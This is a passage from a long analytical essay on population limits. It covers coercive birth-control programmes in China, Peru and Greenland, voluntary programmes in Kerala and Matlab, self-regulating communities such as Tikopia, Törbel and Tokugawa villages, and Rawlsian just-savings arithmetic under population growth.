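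South Korea's ratio also reached about 116 around 1990 with no limit on births, so a preference for sons and a wish for small families can produce the same result. Goodkind argued in 2015 that other researchers blamed the Chinese restrictions too readily. But the pattern within families suggests that the rules mattered. Using a 2005 survey, Zhu, Lu and Hesketh (2009) found a nearly normal ratio among first births, but 146 boys per 100 girls among second births in the countryside. Many rural couples with one daughter could legally have only one more child, and made sure it was a son.

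### Peru's sterilizations

Peru's president Alberto Fujimori presented his family planning programme of 1996 to 2000 as a way to widen access to contraception. Doctors sterilized more than 314,000 women and 24,000 men under it, according to *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, 2026), the official summary of a judgment by Latin America's regional human rights court. The judges found that the highest levels of the state had directed the policy and that officials, who received incentives for each woman they recruited, mainly pursued poor, rural and Indigenous women.

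The case concerned Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three who went to a village health post in June 1997 to see a dentist. Nurses then repeatedly visited her at home to persuade her to have her tubes tied. She signed a form on 1 July, and two days later staff operated on her in a room that lacked emergency equipment. She had a severe allergic reaction and died on 22 July. The judges held that her signature was not consent, because staff had obtained it through pressure and without properly explaining the risks or alternatives.

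The records cannot establish how many of the other patients truly agreed, because a signed form like Celia Ramos's does not prove consent. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Seeking Justice for Women Forcibly Sterilized in Peru* reports that consent was missing or incomplete in the records of 59 per cent of some 272,000 operations, but counts only about 7,000 women as forcibly sterilized. Jara (2026), in *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*, puts the number sterilized without consent at over 300,000, which treats nearly every operation as forced.

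The demographic effect was probably small. Fertility in Peru had already fallen from nearly seven children per woman in the 1960s to about 3.5 in 1996, and it continued to fall after the programme ended. The programme operated on only about one in twenty women of childbearing age, many of whom already had several children.

In its November 2025 judgment, the court ordered Peru to investigate Ramos's death and apologise publicly. But in October 2026 a prosecutor closed the main criminal investigation, which had named 4,172 victims and 52 suspects. Jara reports that the prosecutor still recognised that the operations were systematic and amounted to a crime against humanity. Amnesty International USA's *Peru* (2026) explains that he relied on a 2024 law that lets time limits apply to such crimes if they were committed before July 2002. According to Jara, the court had expressly forbidden Peru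 to use time limits in this case. The closure is not yet final, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has asked Peru to reverse it and repeal the law, as Palomino's *La CIDH pide revertir el archivo de las esterilizaciones forzadas* (2026) reports.

### Coils in Greenland and the Genocide Convention

Denmark ran Greenland's health service until the end of 1991. In the 1960s, Danish officials worried about what housing and schools for a fast-growing population would cost, and doctors began fitting coils in large numbers of women and girls, often without asking or telling them. Some were schoolgirls whom doctors had called in for routine examinations. Others received injections of the contraceptive Depo-Provera against their will.

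By the end of 1970, at least 4,070 women had coils, according to a 2025 inquiry cited in B.T.'s *14 grønlandske kvinder har fået afslag på godtgørelse i spiralsag* (2026). That was about half of all Greenlandic women of childbearing age, though the count includes women who wanted a coil. Yearly births fell from about 1,700 in the mid-1960s to under 700 a decade later. This programme probably had the largest effect of the four relative to population, even if some of the women would have chosen contraception anyway.

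The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised in August 2025 and again at a ceremony in Greenland's capital a month later. The Danish parliament approved compensation on 27 August 2026, according to All Things Nordic's *Denmark Approved Compensation for Greenlandic Women Subjected to Contraception Without Consent* (2026). Each woman can claim 300,000 kroner (about 40,000 euros), and Noviny.sk's *Dánsko odškodní tisíce grónskych žien* (2026) reports that about 4,500 are eligible. By early November more than 1,000 had applied and 314 had been awarded compensation, according to B.T. Denmark also settled a lawsuit by 143 women. Denmark pays nothing for coils that doctors fitted after 1991, although the practice continued for a time under Greenland's own administration.

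Two expert reports followed on 28 August. According to Hviid (2026), in *Ekspert-rapporter*, both conclude that the practice violated the right to family life. They differ on whether it could have been genocide.

Article II(d) of the Genocide Convention covers "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". Such measures are genocide only if whoever imposes them also intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. A government that wants fewer births to save money on schools does not meet this test merely because the births it prevents are all in one ethnic group. The number of births prevented can be evidence of intent to destroy the group, but that intent must still be shown.

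Jonas Christoffersen, a co-author of one of the reports, told Trolle (2026, *Jurist*) that there was "zero evidence" of genocide, because nothing indicated that anyone had wanted to destroy the Greenlandic population. According to Okkels (2026, *Var det folkedrab?*), the other report, by the two remaining members of the official expert group, leaves the question open. Greenland's government rejected Christoffersen's report for departing from its terms of reference and said it could not decide between the two conclusions, according to *Grønlands regering* (B.T., 2026).

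China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang, raises the same issue. The region's birth rate roughly halved between 2017 and 2019, while the government was loosening birth limits for most other Chinese. In 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, concluded that China had committed genocide, based on article II(d) alone. China denies it, and no international court has ruled on it.

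An equal limit on all humans would not easily fit the definition, since the Convention protects particular groups within humanity. A nominally equal limit could still fit the definition if its designers meant to destroy a group whose members have large families.

### Kerala and Matlab

Some places reduced births quickly with little or no force. Kerala, a state in southern India, had unusually good schools and clinics for its income, and by 1991 more than four fifths of its women could read. Its fertility rate fell from 3.0 children per woman in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991. China's rate fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in the same period.

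Kerala used incentives as well as schooling. In July 1971, doctors at a camp in its Ernakulam district sterilized more than 60,000 men, each of whom received cash and goods worth several weeks of a labourer's wages. A very poor man may find such an offer hard to refuse. Still, Murthi, Guio and Drèze (1995) compared 296 Indian districts, and their findings support the usual explanation of Kerala's success. Fertility was lower where more women could read and had paid work, and average income made little difference.

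Matlab, a poor farming area in Bangladesh, provides better evidence because researchers there compared villages with and without an added contraceptive service. In 1975 the Cholera Research Laboratory, an international research institute, had workers hand out contraceptive pills door to door. Use rose and then declined, partly because nobody helped women with side effects. In October 1977 the laboratory tried a different design in about 70 villages, where trained local women visited every married woman roughly once a fortnight, offered several methods and followed up on problems. A similar number of villages had only the ordinary government service. The laboratory was already recording every birth and death in both groups of villages.

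In the villages the workers visited, the share of married women using contraception rose from under a tenth to about a third within 18 months. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz later compared 141 of the villages and found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 per cent lower in those the workers visited. The gap lasted until at least 1996. Women's health improved too, and more of their children survived.

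The design had weaknesses. The institute divided Matlab into two blocks instead of assigning villages at random, and later added maternal and child health services in the villages that received visits, so the health gains cannot all be attributed to contraception. Frequent visits were also expensive. A 15 per cent reduction would lower fertility from 6 children per woman to only about 5.1. But fertility was falling in both areas, and in Bangladesh as a whole it fell to about 3.3 by the mid-1990s. The national programme paid people to accept sterilization, so it was less purely voluntary than the one in Matlab.

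### Sen's case for cooperation

Amartya Sen used Kerala to argue against what he called the "override" of family decisions, in which a government uses law or economic penalties to make people have fewer children than they would choose. Under the alternative, "collaboration", the government expands schooling, health care, contraception and women's opportunities, and leaves the decision to parents. He traced this contrast to a dispute between Malthus and the French philosopher Condorcet, who expected educated people to limit their families voluntarily.

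Sen objects first to the loss of freedom, which he thinks matters even when a policy achieves its aim. He also doubts that coercion achieves much. Kerala did not use coercion, and its fertility rate was higher than China's in 1979 but later fell below it. In the early 1990s, the infant death rate for girls in Kerala was about half that in China. Coercion can also provoke people into rejecting contraception altogether, as many Indian men did after 1977.

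Starting the comparison in 1979 favours Sen's argument because it leaves out China's steep fertility decline in the 1970s, which occurred under considerable government pressure. Goodkind would add that China reached very low fertility two or three decades earlier than expected from its income. Sen can reply that China had also invested heavily in schools and rural clinics, so it is unclear how much coercion contributed to the decline.

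His case is strongest where many births are unwanted, as in Matlab, because helping people carry out their plans then also slows population growth. It is weaker if couples with good schools, good clinics and a secure income still want three children. Most populations in that position today want fewer, though some small communities do not.

### Recurring failures

In India and China, leaders set numerical targets and held subordinates responsible for meeting them. A clerk who had to produce ten sterilizations by Friday gained nothing by explaining the risks or sending away a man who was unsure. Incentives put nurses in Peru in the same position. The targets also counted operations rather than births prevented, so sterilizing a man of 60 counted as much as sterilizing a man of 25.

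Officials under this pressure targeted the people least able to resist, such as landless labourers, Quechua-speaking villagers and schoolgirls under a colonial health service. In China, a wealthy couple could pay the fine for a second child, while a poor couple might lose their livestock or house. China's 2010 census found about 13 million people without the household registration needed for school and health insurance, many of them children whose parents had exceeded the limit. The government did not order officials to register them all until around the time it ended the one-child policy.

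People who complained had little recourse. Celia Ramos's husband filed a criminal complaint three days after her death, and the authorities closed it within five months. The wider Peruvian investigation ran for more than two decades without a trial. Palomino notes that one of the suspects is now a senator for the political movement that promoted the law behind the investigation's closure. In China, the self-taught lawyer Chen Guangcheng documented thousands of forced abortions and sterilizations in one city in 2005, and a court sentenced him to more than four years in prison.

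Rules were also easier to start than to end. When the Chinese leadership announced the one-child policy in 1980, it suggested that the policy could change in 30 years. Fertility was below replacement by the early 1990s, but the limit lasted until the end of 2015. By then a large bureaucracy depended on it, and 24 provinces had collected about 20 billion yuan in fines in 2012 alone.

A milder Indian rule has lasted even longer. In 1976 parliament froze each state's number of seats using a base-year head count, its 1971 population, so that states which slowed their growth would not lose influence. The freeze was due to expire after 25 years, but in 2002 parliament extended it until the first census after 2026. By the 2011 census, a member of parliament from Uttar Pradesh represented 2.5 million people and one from Kerala about 1.7 million. The freeze became harder to remove over time because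 removing it would shift more power between states.

### A limit and the means of enforcing it

People who defend population caps, such as Conly, say that this history is evidence against certain methods but not against the idea of a limit. They are right about three of the four programmes, because only China set a national maximum number of children per couple. India's central government and Peru counted operations, and the Danish doctors did not announce a limit. The Indian state of Maharashtra passed a bill to make sterilization compulsory after a third child, but it never took effect. These three programmes are therefore evidence about doctors operating without consent, which a cap does not require.

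China's experience is harder to dismiss, because permits and fines were central to its system and force accompanied them for decades. In June 2012, Feng Jianmei was seven months pregnant with a second child in Shaanxi province, and her family could not pay the 40,000 yuan that officials demanded. The officials held her down and had the pregnancy ended by injection. National rules prohibited this, and the government later punished several of those responsible. But once a woman is pregnant, a fine can reduce the number of births only if it pressures her into an abortion. An official whose career depends on that number therefore has a motive to use force, even when the law forbids it.

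A government could weaken that motive by never judging officials on the number of births and by accepting the children of parents who ignore the limit. The limit would then amount to a charge on large families, and the population could still exceed the cap. Compulsory contraception that lasted until a couple received permission to have a child would prevent the extra births, but it would interfere with everyone's body to stop the few who would ignore the limit.

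Gentler enforcement would not solve the problem of missing girls. Where parents strongly prefer sons, a limit of one or two children gives them a reason to select the sex even if no official uses physical force. A different culture might avoid this, and letting parents trade their allowances would reduce the effect but not end it.

These cases provide no evidence about limits that people impose on themselves. India carried out its drive while elections were suspended, and voters rejected the government responsible as soon as they could. Chinese couples never voted on the one-child policy, and Greenlandic women didn't know about the policy imposed on them.

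## How small bounded communities regulated their own numbers

Islanders and mountain villagers lived within fixed limits long before governments had population policies. They made most of their own rules and knew the people who had to follow them. Anthropologists and historians have studied a few of these communities closely enough to work out what kept their numbers down and who bore the burden.

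### Tikopia

Tikopia, in the south-west Pacific, covers about five square kilometres, and people have lived there for nearly 3,000 years. The New Zealand anthropologist Raymond Firth spent a year on the island in 1928–29 and counted just under 1,300 inhabitants. In *We, the Tikopia* (1936) he described people who deliberately matched family size to food. One islander told him that family size had to match the size of the orchard, because children with too few trees would steal. At a yearly ceremony, a speaker urged couples, in the chiefs' name, to have few children.

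The Overpopulation Project's *Do three Pacific islands provide lessons for achieving a sustainable human population?* lists six ways Tikopians limited their numbers: contraception, celibacy, abortion, infanticide, suicide and banishment. Heads of families ordered some young men not to marry, and Firth found these were usually younger brothers. They could take lovers but were not supposed to father children. An unmarried woman who became pregnant might have hot stones placed on her stomach to end the pregnancy. Fathers decided whether a newborn would live, and chiefs could banish people who committed crimes.

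Young men also left by choice, in canoes that often never arrived. Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) reports that sea voyages killed 81 men and three women between 1929 and 1952 and caused more than a third of all deaths among young bachelors. Many of these men wanted adventure and expected to survive, so "population policy" is too strong a term for the voyages. But a man with little land and no prospect of marriage had less reason to stay.

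Missionaries and colonial officials opposed infanticide and encouraged marriage. By 1952 the population had reached about 1,750, a rise of 1.4 per cent a year since Firth's first count, and cyclones then brought famine. Spillius (1953), in *Charts of Births, Abortions, Infanticide, Pregnancies*, still listed abortions and infanticide alongside births for the year to March 1953. Many Tikopians later settled on other islands, and according to Diamond the chiefs now allow only 1,115 people to live on Tikopia. This cap limits residence rather than births, and it works because other Tikopians can live elsewhere.

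Nobody knows how steady Tikopia's population was before Firth arrived. Oral traditions describe a struggle in which islanders killed most of one group and drove another out to sea. Occasional disasters may therefore have affected the long-run average population as much as families' efforts to limit their size.

### Törbel

Törbel is a village in the Swiss canton of Valais. It has about 600 people, or 481 by the more recent count in House of Switzerland's *The Swiss village that changed ecology*. The American anthropologist Robert Netting began studying it in 1970. According to Swissinfo's *The Swiss mountain village that inspired a Nobel Prize and digital governance*, he found that the village had gone at least seven centuries without a resident aristocracy or a recognisable group of landless workers.

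In 1483, 22 residents of Törbel signed an agreement that closed the common pastures and forests to outsiders. Netting explains in *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (1976) that a stranger who bought land there gained no right to graze animals or cut timber. From 1517, no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official kept half of the fines he collected from anyone who broke this rule.

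In Törbel, each family's winter hay came from its own meadows, so having more children did not entitle a family to more cows. Parents divided their land equally among their children, so each additional child reduced its siblings' shares but not the neighbours' land. This in effect divided Törbel's resources by family, much as if each family's share had been fixed by its head count in a base year.

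Most people waited to marry until they had enough land for a household, which often meant waiting for a parent to die or retire. This reduced births, although nobody set a limit on them. Netting's *Patterns of Marriage in a Swiss Alpine Village*, which covers marriages from 1667 to 1974, finds that women first married at 28 on average and men at 31, and that roughly a fifth of women and a quarter of men never married. Delaying or forgoing marriage is the preventive check that Malthus described, and parents enforced it through their control of land.

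The table gives Netting's averages per couple, grouped by when the couple married. Subtracting emigrants from the children who reached 20 gives roughly how many adults each couple left in the village.

| Couples who married in | Children who reached 20 | Children who emigrated for good | Adults left in the village | Share of grown children who never married |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–49 | 1.86 | 0.06 | 1.80 | 22% |
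| 1750–99 | 2.84 | 0.28 | 2.56 | 20% |
| 1800–49 | 3.09 | 0.79 | 2.30 | 29% |
| 1850–99 | 3.22 | 0.92 | 2.30 | 33% |
| 1900–49 | 4.46 | 2.38 | 2.08 | 30% |

The earliest figures are the least certain, because the registers do not record what became of some children. After 1750, late marriage and celibacy slowed growth but did not stop it, while better food and falling child mortality increased it. About a tenth of the grown children of couples who married in 1750–99 emigrated, compared with more than half for couples who married in 1900–49. Without emigration, the later couples would have left more than four adults each in a village that had room for about two per couple.

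Historians have asked whether Alpine villages regulated their own numbers. *The changing balance of population and resource* (2009), a chapter from Pier Paolo Viazzo's history of the Alps, raises the possibility that permanent emigration, more than lower fertility, kept population in line with resources. This was increasingly true in Törbel. The villagers wanted to protect their pastures and keep their farms large enough to live on, and slow population growth was a result. There is little sign that they were aiming at a particular population.

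Netting found that birth order made little difference to a person's chance of staying single. But those still at home after their siblings had married tended to marry later, and a person with four or more married siblings married five years later than average. The delay was longer for women than for men, and Netting suggests that younger daughters often stayed to nurse their parents. Five brothers who carried tourists and supplies by mule gave all their earnings to their father for years, then married on the same day in 1921, when the eldest was 39. Men who emigrated could marry sooner, but until the twentieth century they gave up their rights to the common pasture and forest.

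### Villages in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's population hardly grew in the later part of the Tokugawa period (1603–1868), when a line of military rulers kept the country at peace. Official counts, which left out the warrior class, recorded about 26 million people in 1721 and 27 million in 1846. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom 1990) gives this growth as 0.025 per cent a year.

Part of the explanation may lie in how villages shared their forests and meadows. Margaret McKean, in *Making the Commons Work*, shows that the right to use them belonged to households, not individuals. A household of ten got the same share as a household of four, so each person got less. A large family couldn't gain a second share just by splitting in two, because it needed the village's permission to set up a branch household. Some villages that regarded themselves as full allowed a new household only when an old one died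 out. McKean concludes that nobody had children to claim more of the commons, or counted on the commons to support a family that had too many.

These rules gave parents a reason to keep families small. In eastern Japan, many did so by killing newborns, a practice they called *mabiki*, or "thinning the shoots". Drixler's *Mabiki* reports that couples in parts of the region raised only two or three children in the eighteenth century. The parents believed they were acting responsibly towards the children they chose to keep.

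Infanticide leaves few direct records, so the historian Fabian Drixler had to estimate it. According to Robert Eskildsen's review of *Mabiki*, Drixler used 3,300 population registers from more than a thousand villages and worked backwards from the surviving children to the number of births. Eskildsen considers the assumptions this requires about natural child deaths plausible, but suspends judgement on a simulation that compares infanticide with abortion. Drixler found that infanticide was common, was only sometimes selective by sex, and became less frequent in the nineteenth century.

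Parents decided to kill babies without orders from their villages. They were influenced by neighbours who thought large families led to poverty, and by priests who promised that rituals could turn a dead soul into a divine ancestor. Regional lords opposed the killings because fewer farmers meant less tax. They monitored pregnancies and paid people to raise children, while posters showed women who killed babies as she-devils.

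Low growth was therefore not a national plan, and population trends differed widely between regions. In Shimotsuke, a province north of present-day Tokyo, the official population count fell by about a third between 1721 and 1846, partly because of famine, while the population grew in much of western Japan. Parents who each tried to protect their own household could not stop the decline once the village had land to spare.

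The culture of small families did not last either. By 1925, women in the same region were having nearly six children each, where people had once thought four extravagant. Drixler calls this a reverse fertility transition. It is a reason not to rely on a custom of small families to protect a reserve for centuries, even if the custom has already lasted several generations.

### The Hutterites, who bought more land

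The Hutterites are a Christian group who own property in common and live in farming colonies. They moved from Russia to the Dakota Territory in the 1870s. The sociologists Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer reported in the 1950s that the community had grown from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950. Married women typically had more than ten children. Growth averaged 4.3 per cent a year, enough to double the population every 16 or 17 years.

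A colony feeds and houses all its children, so parents hardly notice the cost of another birth. But members do not overuse what they share. They eat together, work under elected managers and can see who is idle. Their high fertility depended on the whole colony's savings, which were used to buy land for a second colony. The colony divided when it reached roughly 130 to 150 people. If a colony had been unable to expand, after a century of such growth nearly 70 people would have had to live off land that once supported one.

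In the 1940s the Canadian province of Alberta first banned land sales to Hutterites and then restricted where new colonies could go. Many colonies responded by buying land in Saskatchewan and Montana. Hutterite fertility fell by roughly half later in the century, partly because women married later and more of them used contraception. In a closed reserve, the colonies could not have expanded elsewhere and would have had to lower their fertility much sooner.

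### Which of Ostrom's principles the communities met

Ostrom compared long-lasting pastures, forests and irrigation systems, including those of Törbel and three Japanese villages, and found eight design principles that most of them shared. The table lists these in simplified form. She did not study Tikopia, so its entries are rough judgements.

| Design principle | Tikopia | Törbel | Tokugawa villages |
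|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits to the resource and its users | Yes | Yes | Yes, by household |
| Rules on use and labour that suit local conditions | Yes | Yes, cows matched to winter hay | Yes, set harvest days and shared labour |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | No, chiefs and family heads decided | Male citizens only | Heads of eligible households only |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Informal, by neighbours | Yes | Yes, patrols or neighbours |
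| Penalties that rise with the offence | Partly | Yes, fines | Yes, from a gift of sake to banishment |
| Cheap local ways to settle disputes | Yes, through chiefs | Yes | Yes |
| Outside authorities accept local rules | Until missions and colonial rule | Yes | Yes for the commons, no for infanticide |
| Smaller bodies organised within larger ones | Yes, families within clans | Yes, village within canton | Yes, household groups within villages |

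These principles concern how people use a resource. Törbel's officials counted cows, and Japanese patrols looked for people cutting grass before the permitted day, but neither monitored births. Hutterite colonies would meet most of the principles too, and they had some of the highest fertility ever recorded. Good management of a commons is therefore compatible with rapid population growth, as long as someone can add to the commons.

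It is also hard to tell cause from effect. Ostrom chose cases that had survived, and she lists stable populations among the conditions they shared. A stable population may have helped the rules last, since people who expect to have the same neighbours for life care about their reputation and their grandchildren's pastures. The rules may also have helped keep the population stable. Ostrom calls her list speculative and does not claim that every principle is necessary.

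Penalties work less well for limiting births than for protecting common land, because a village cannot confiscate a child, who will need food for life whatever fine the parents pay. In one Japanese village, a patrol found thirty people, some from leading households, cutting poles in a closed forest because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their vegetables. The village settled the matter with a donation to its school. More often, villages confiscated what offenders had cut, along with their tools and horses, and charged a fine to return the tools and horses.

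The villages did well to give each household a definite share and let it decide how many people would live on it. They did not have to police births, but one family, including its children, bore all the consequences of a mistake.

### Births on a multi-generation spacecraft

A ship that takes centuries to reach another star would be more tightly closed than any village. People who write about such voyages have mostly asked how few people could make the journey. The anthropologist John Moore suggested in 2002 that about 160 people would be enough for a 200-year voyage, and that half as many might be enough if women waited until their late thirties to have children. In 2014 another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, recommended about 40,000 people for a voyage of five generations, partly so that the population could recover from a disaster.

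In 2018 the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin and the physicist Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year journey and found that a much smaller starting crew, 98 people, could complete it. Their simulation checks the population every year, restricts births when the ship is nearly full and prevents close relatives from having children together. The result depends on the crew obeying such rules for more than 200 generations, far longer than any of the historical communities kept a similar rule.

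Suppose a ship has room for 500 people who live to 80 on average. It can have about six births a year. By chance, a year might bring three more or three fewer births than planned, and several such years in a row could overload the life support or leave too few people to run the ship. Its crew would need to plan almost every pregnancy. In a population of billions, chance differences between families would almost cancel out, so a large reserve needs only the right average number of children per couple. It could let one couple have five children and another none, which a small ship could rarely allow.

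In 2018, the philosopher Konrad Szocik and colleagues suggested that conditions in a Mars settlement might require a more permissive approach to abortion than many societies accept. The founders could consider such rules before leaving Earth, but their children would be born under them, with no practical way to leave.

### From villages to billions

Villagers' knowledge of one another's affairs is the easiest feature of village life to replace. In Törbel, herdsmen counted the cows as soon as the herd reached the pasture, and everybody knew who was courting whom. Governments already register births, and a computer could record every claim on a reserve. The Tokugawa rulers combined official records with pressure from neighbours by making groups of five to ten households answer for one another's taxes and offences. McKean describes this as unjust but efficient.

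Agreement is harder to reach when more communities are involved. Several Japanese villages often shared one commons, and poor mountain villages quarrelled with richer lowland ones about how to use it. Over the Tokugawa period, single-village commons tended to replace shared ones. If a few neighbouring villages could not agree about grass and timber, the prospect of eight billion people agreeing on a single set of rules for their families looks unpromising.

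Ostrom's last principle suggests dividing the reserve among many small groups, each with its own share and rules. The largest community she studied had about 15,000 members, and at that size humanity would need more than 550,000 groups. Larger bodies would have to settle disputes between groups and decide what to do for children whose group had outgrown its share. This is not far-fetched, since national governments already do something similar for towns. But the groups could not rely on the wish for neighbours' good opinion to restrain one another.

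No institution could fully replace the ability to send people elsewhere. Törbel's surplus children went to other parts of Switzerland or abroad, Japan's went to cities where death rates were high, and the Hutterites bought farms from their neighbours. If every group in a reserve were full, people who left one would have to displace somebody in another. Shrinking groups could take in some of them, and with today's low fertility there might be many such groups. But if every community in the reserve were growing, each would have to match births to deaths without the outlet for surplus people that nearly all the historical examples had.

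### Whether local consent makes the rules fair

The people who made the rules seldom bore the greatest burden from them. Only men could vote in Törbel, although women delayed marriage for years to care for their parents. In some Japanese villages, more than half the population had no rights in the commons or the assembly. On Tikopia, the family head who forbade a younger brother to marry was usually married himself.

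One way to test such a rule is to ask whether people would accept it before they knew their sex or birth order. Törbel does fairly well on inheritance and marriage, since sons and daughters received equal shares and birth order made little difference to the chance of marrying. It does much worse on voting and the care of old parents. Tikopia's rule for younger brothers fails the test more clearly. The island might have had just as few births if families had drawn lots for who could marry, or if all the brothers had married and had one child each.

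Giving every adult a vote would have met much of this objection and would probably have changed the rules, but it could not have made infanticide fair. A newborn loses its whole life for the benefit of its siblings, and nobody else is entitled to agree to that on its behalf. A daughter who marries late, by contrast, agrees to it herself and may get something in return for the years of family life she gives up, such as the farmhouse.

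## What each generation must save for a larger next one

Parents in Törbel who had many children left each of them less land. A whole generation faces a similar choice, except that it can also leave things it has made, such as machines, buildings and knowledge. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of how much a generation must leave the next, but he said very little about how many people would share it.

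### Rawls's savings principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971), fair principles are those that people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or position in society. When they consider savings, they also don't know which generation they belong to, or whether their society is rich or poor. They must agree on what fraction of its income a society has to save at each level of wealth, assuming that all other generations will follow the same rule.

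To find the right rate for each level, they imagine themselves as parents and ask how much they would willingly set aside for their children and how much they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents. They then look for a figure that seems fair from both sides. A poor society would save little and a richer one more. Once just institutions are secure, people only have to maintain society's capital, not add to it. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, calls these two stages the accumulation phase and the steady-state phase.

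Rawls thought the steady-state phase could begin at a modest standard of living. People have to save to make just institutions possible, but after that their descendants have no claim to be richer than they were. He rejected the utilitarian alternative of maximizing total well-being across all generations because it could demand heavy sacrifices from poor early generations to benefit much richer later ones. He added that it could demand these sacrifices simply because more capital would support a larger population. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he repeated that a just society need not keep growing richer, and allowed for John Stuart Mill's idea of a stationary economy.

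Rawls had trouble explaining why the people behind the veil would agree to save at all. They know they all belong to the same generation, and nothing they decide can change what earlier generations saved. In 1971 he assumed they care about their immediate descendants. He later asked instead which principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. According to Mogensen's *The good news about just saving*, many philosophers think Rawls's attempts failed, although the later version is an improvement.

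Picchio keeps the later version but argues that it leads to a different principle that requires continual economic growth, because people would want their predecessors to have made them as rich as possible. Nobody could follow this principle forever if growth required ever more of a finite reserve.

### A total or an amount per head

Rawls wrote that each generation passes on "a fair equivalent in real capital" in return for what it received. He did not say whether this means the same total or the same amount per person. In *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers*, Meijers (2017) quotes a letter in which Rawls told the economist Edmund Phelps that he had been "taking population size as more or less given, and possibly increasing, or whatever".

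The two readings soon require different amounts of saving. If a population grows by 1 per cent a year, it is 35 per cent larger after a generation of 30 years. If total capital stays the same, each person then has 26 per cent less, and after ten generations about a twentieth of the original amount. To keep capital per head constant, each generation must pass on 35 per cent more than it received.

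Rawls's reason for saving suggests an answer between the two. If the purpose is to sustain just institutions, a generation must leave whatever those institutions will need to serve the next one. Rawls counted knowledge, culture and skills as capital. Any number of people can use the same medical knowledge, but a larger population needs more hospital beds. If a quarter of a society's capital could be shared as medical knowledge can, a generation 35 per cent larger would need about 26 per cent more capital in total.

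For most material things, this comes close to counting per head. A chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* supports this reading by applying a version of Rawls's difference principle to the steady-state phase. That principle judges inequalities by how the worst-off people fare, so a constant total is not enough if more people have to share it.

Setting the saving requirement per head can hurt poor people alive now. In Rawls's theory, the government sets the guaranteed minimum income as high as it can after allowing for the required saving. If high birth rates increase that saving, the minimum must be lower, and poor people without children lose along with everyone else.

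When a population shrinks, maintaining total capital becomes more demanding than maintaining capital per head. At 1.5 children per woman, the next generation is about 71 per cent as large as the current one. A duty to maintain capital per head would let people use up 29 per cent of what they inherited, while a duty to maintain the total would leave each of their successors with 40 per cent more capital. If the forecasts of falling population are right, people will face this version of the problem first.

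Rawls did address population growth in his work on relations between peoples. He imagined two countries that start out equally prosperous, which the philosopher David Miller named Condominium and Procreatia. Condominium's population levels off while Procreatia's keeps growing, and some decades later Condominium is much richer. Rawls thought Condominium owed Procreatia nothing, because each people is responsible for the size of its own population. Meijers accepts this rule only as an incentive for governments to plan ahead, since Procreatia's later citizens did not choose the growth. He thinks other countries would have to help if those citizens became too poor to sustain just institutions.

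### What 1 per cent growth costs

Let *K* be a society's capital, *Y* its yearly income and *n* the yearly growth rate of its population. To keep capital per person constant, people must add *nK* to the stock each year. As a share of income, this is

net saving = *n* × *K*/*Y*

If capital is worth four years' income and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, people must save 4 per cent of their income to keep capital per person constant. They must also replace capital that wears out, which the textbook chapter *Population Growth* includes in its version of the formula. If 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year, replacing it takes another 20 per cent of income, for a total of 24 per cent.

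If people save only the 20 per cent, they end up with less capital per head. The National Academies' *Population Growth and Economic Development* explains that capital per worker falls only until the existing savings rate is enough to sustain it. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, income per worker settles about 9 per cent below what it would be without population growth.

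The decline stops because new workers produce more output, and people save part of that output. In a reserve where humans did no work, additional people would add no output and therefore no savings. Capital per head would fall by about 1 per cent a year as long as the population grew.

Saving cannot replace natural resources that nobody can produce, such as land and sunlight. The amount per person falls at the rate *n* however much people save. How much this matters depends on how heavily production relies on them. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which each input always earns the same share of income. Income per person is then

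*y* = *A* × *k*^*α* × *e*^*β*

where *A* is productivity, *k* is capital per person, *e* is natural resources per person, and *α* and *β* are the shares of income that capital and resources earn. If *k* is constant and *e* falls at the rate *n*, income per person falls unless

productivity growth ≥ *β* × *n*

If resources earn 5 per cent of income and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, productivity has to rise by only 0.05 per cent a year. The table shows both requirements at other growth rates, with capital again worth four years' income.

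| Yearly population growth | Net saving needed | Productivity growth needed if resources earn 5% of income | Productivity growth needed if resources earn 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% of income | 0.025% a year | 0.15% a year |
| 1% | 4% of income | 0.05% a year | 0.3% a year |
| 2% | 8% of income | 0.1% a year | 0.6% a year |
| 4% | 16% of income | 0.2% a year | 1.2% a year |

### Why scarcer resources may do little harm for a long time

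The 5 per cent figure is realistic for today's economy. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) finds that fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture together earn less than 5 per cent of world income. That share has shown no trend over the past half-century, although world population doubled. If producers had found it hard to replace scarce resources with labour and machines, competition for those resources should have pushed the share up.

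At that share, a century of population growth at 1 per cent a year would cut resources per person to 37 per cent of their original level but would lower income per person by only about 5 per cent. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would make up that loss in five years.

Eden and Kuruc argue that a larger population makes people richer, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. Drawing on earlier estimates, they assume that a 1 per cent larger population raises long-run productivity by about 0.3 per cent. Having fewer natural resources per person reduces that gain by only about 0.03 percentage points. By these figures, a world that settled at a population 10 per cent larger would be about 2.6 per cent richer per head.

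This result compares constant populations of different sizes, so it does not show that growth could continue for ever. It also assumes that humans produce the ideas. If AI systems did nearly all the research, an extra person would still use resources but might not lead to any additional discoveries.

### Where substitution ends

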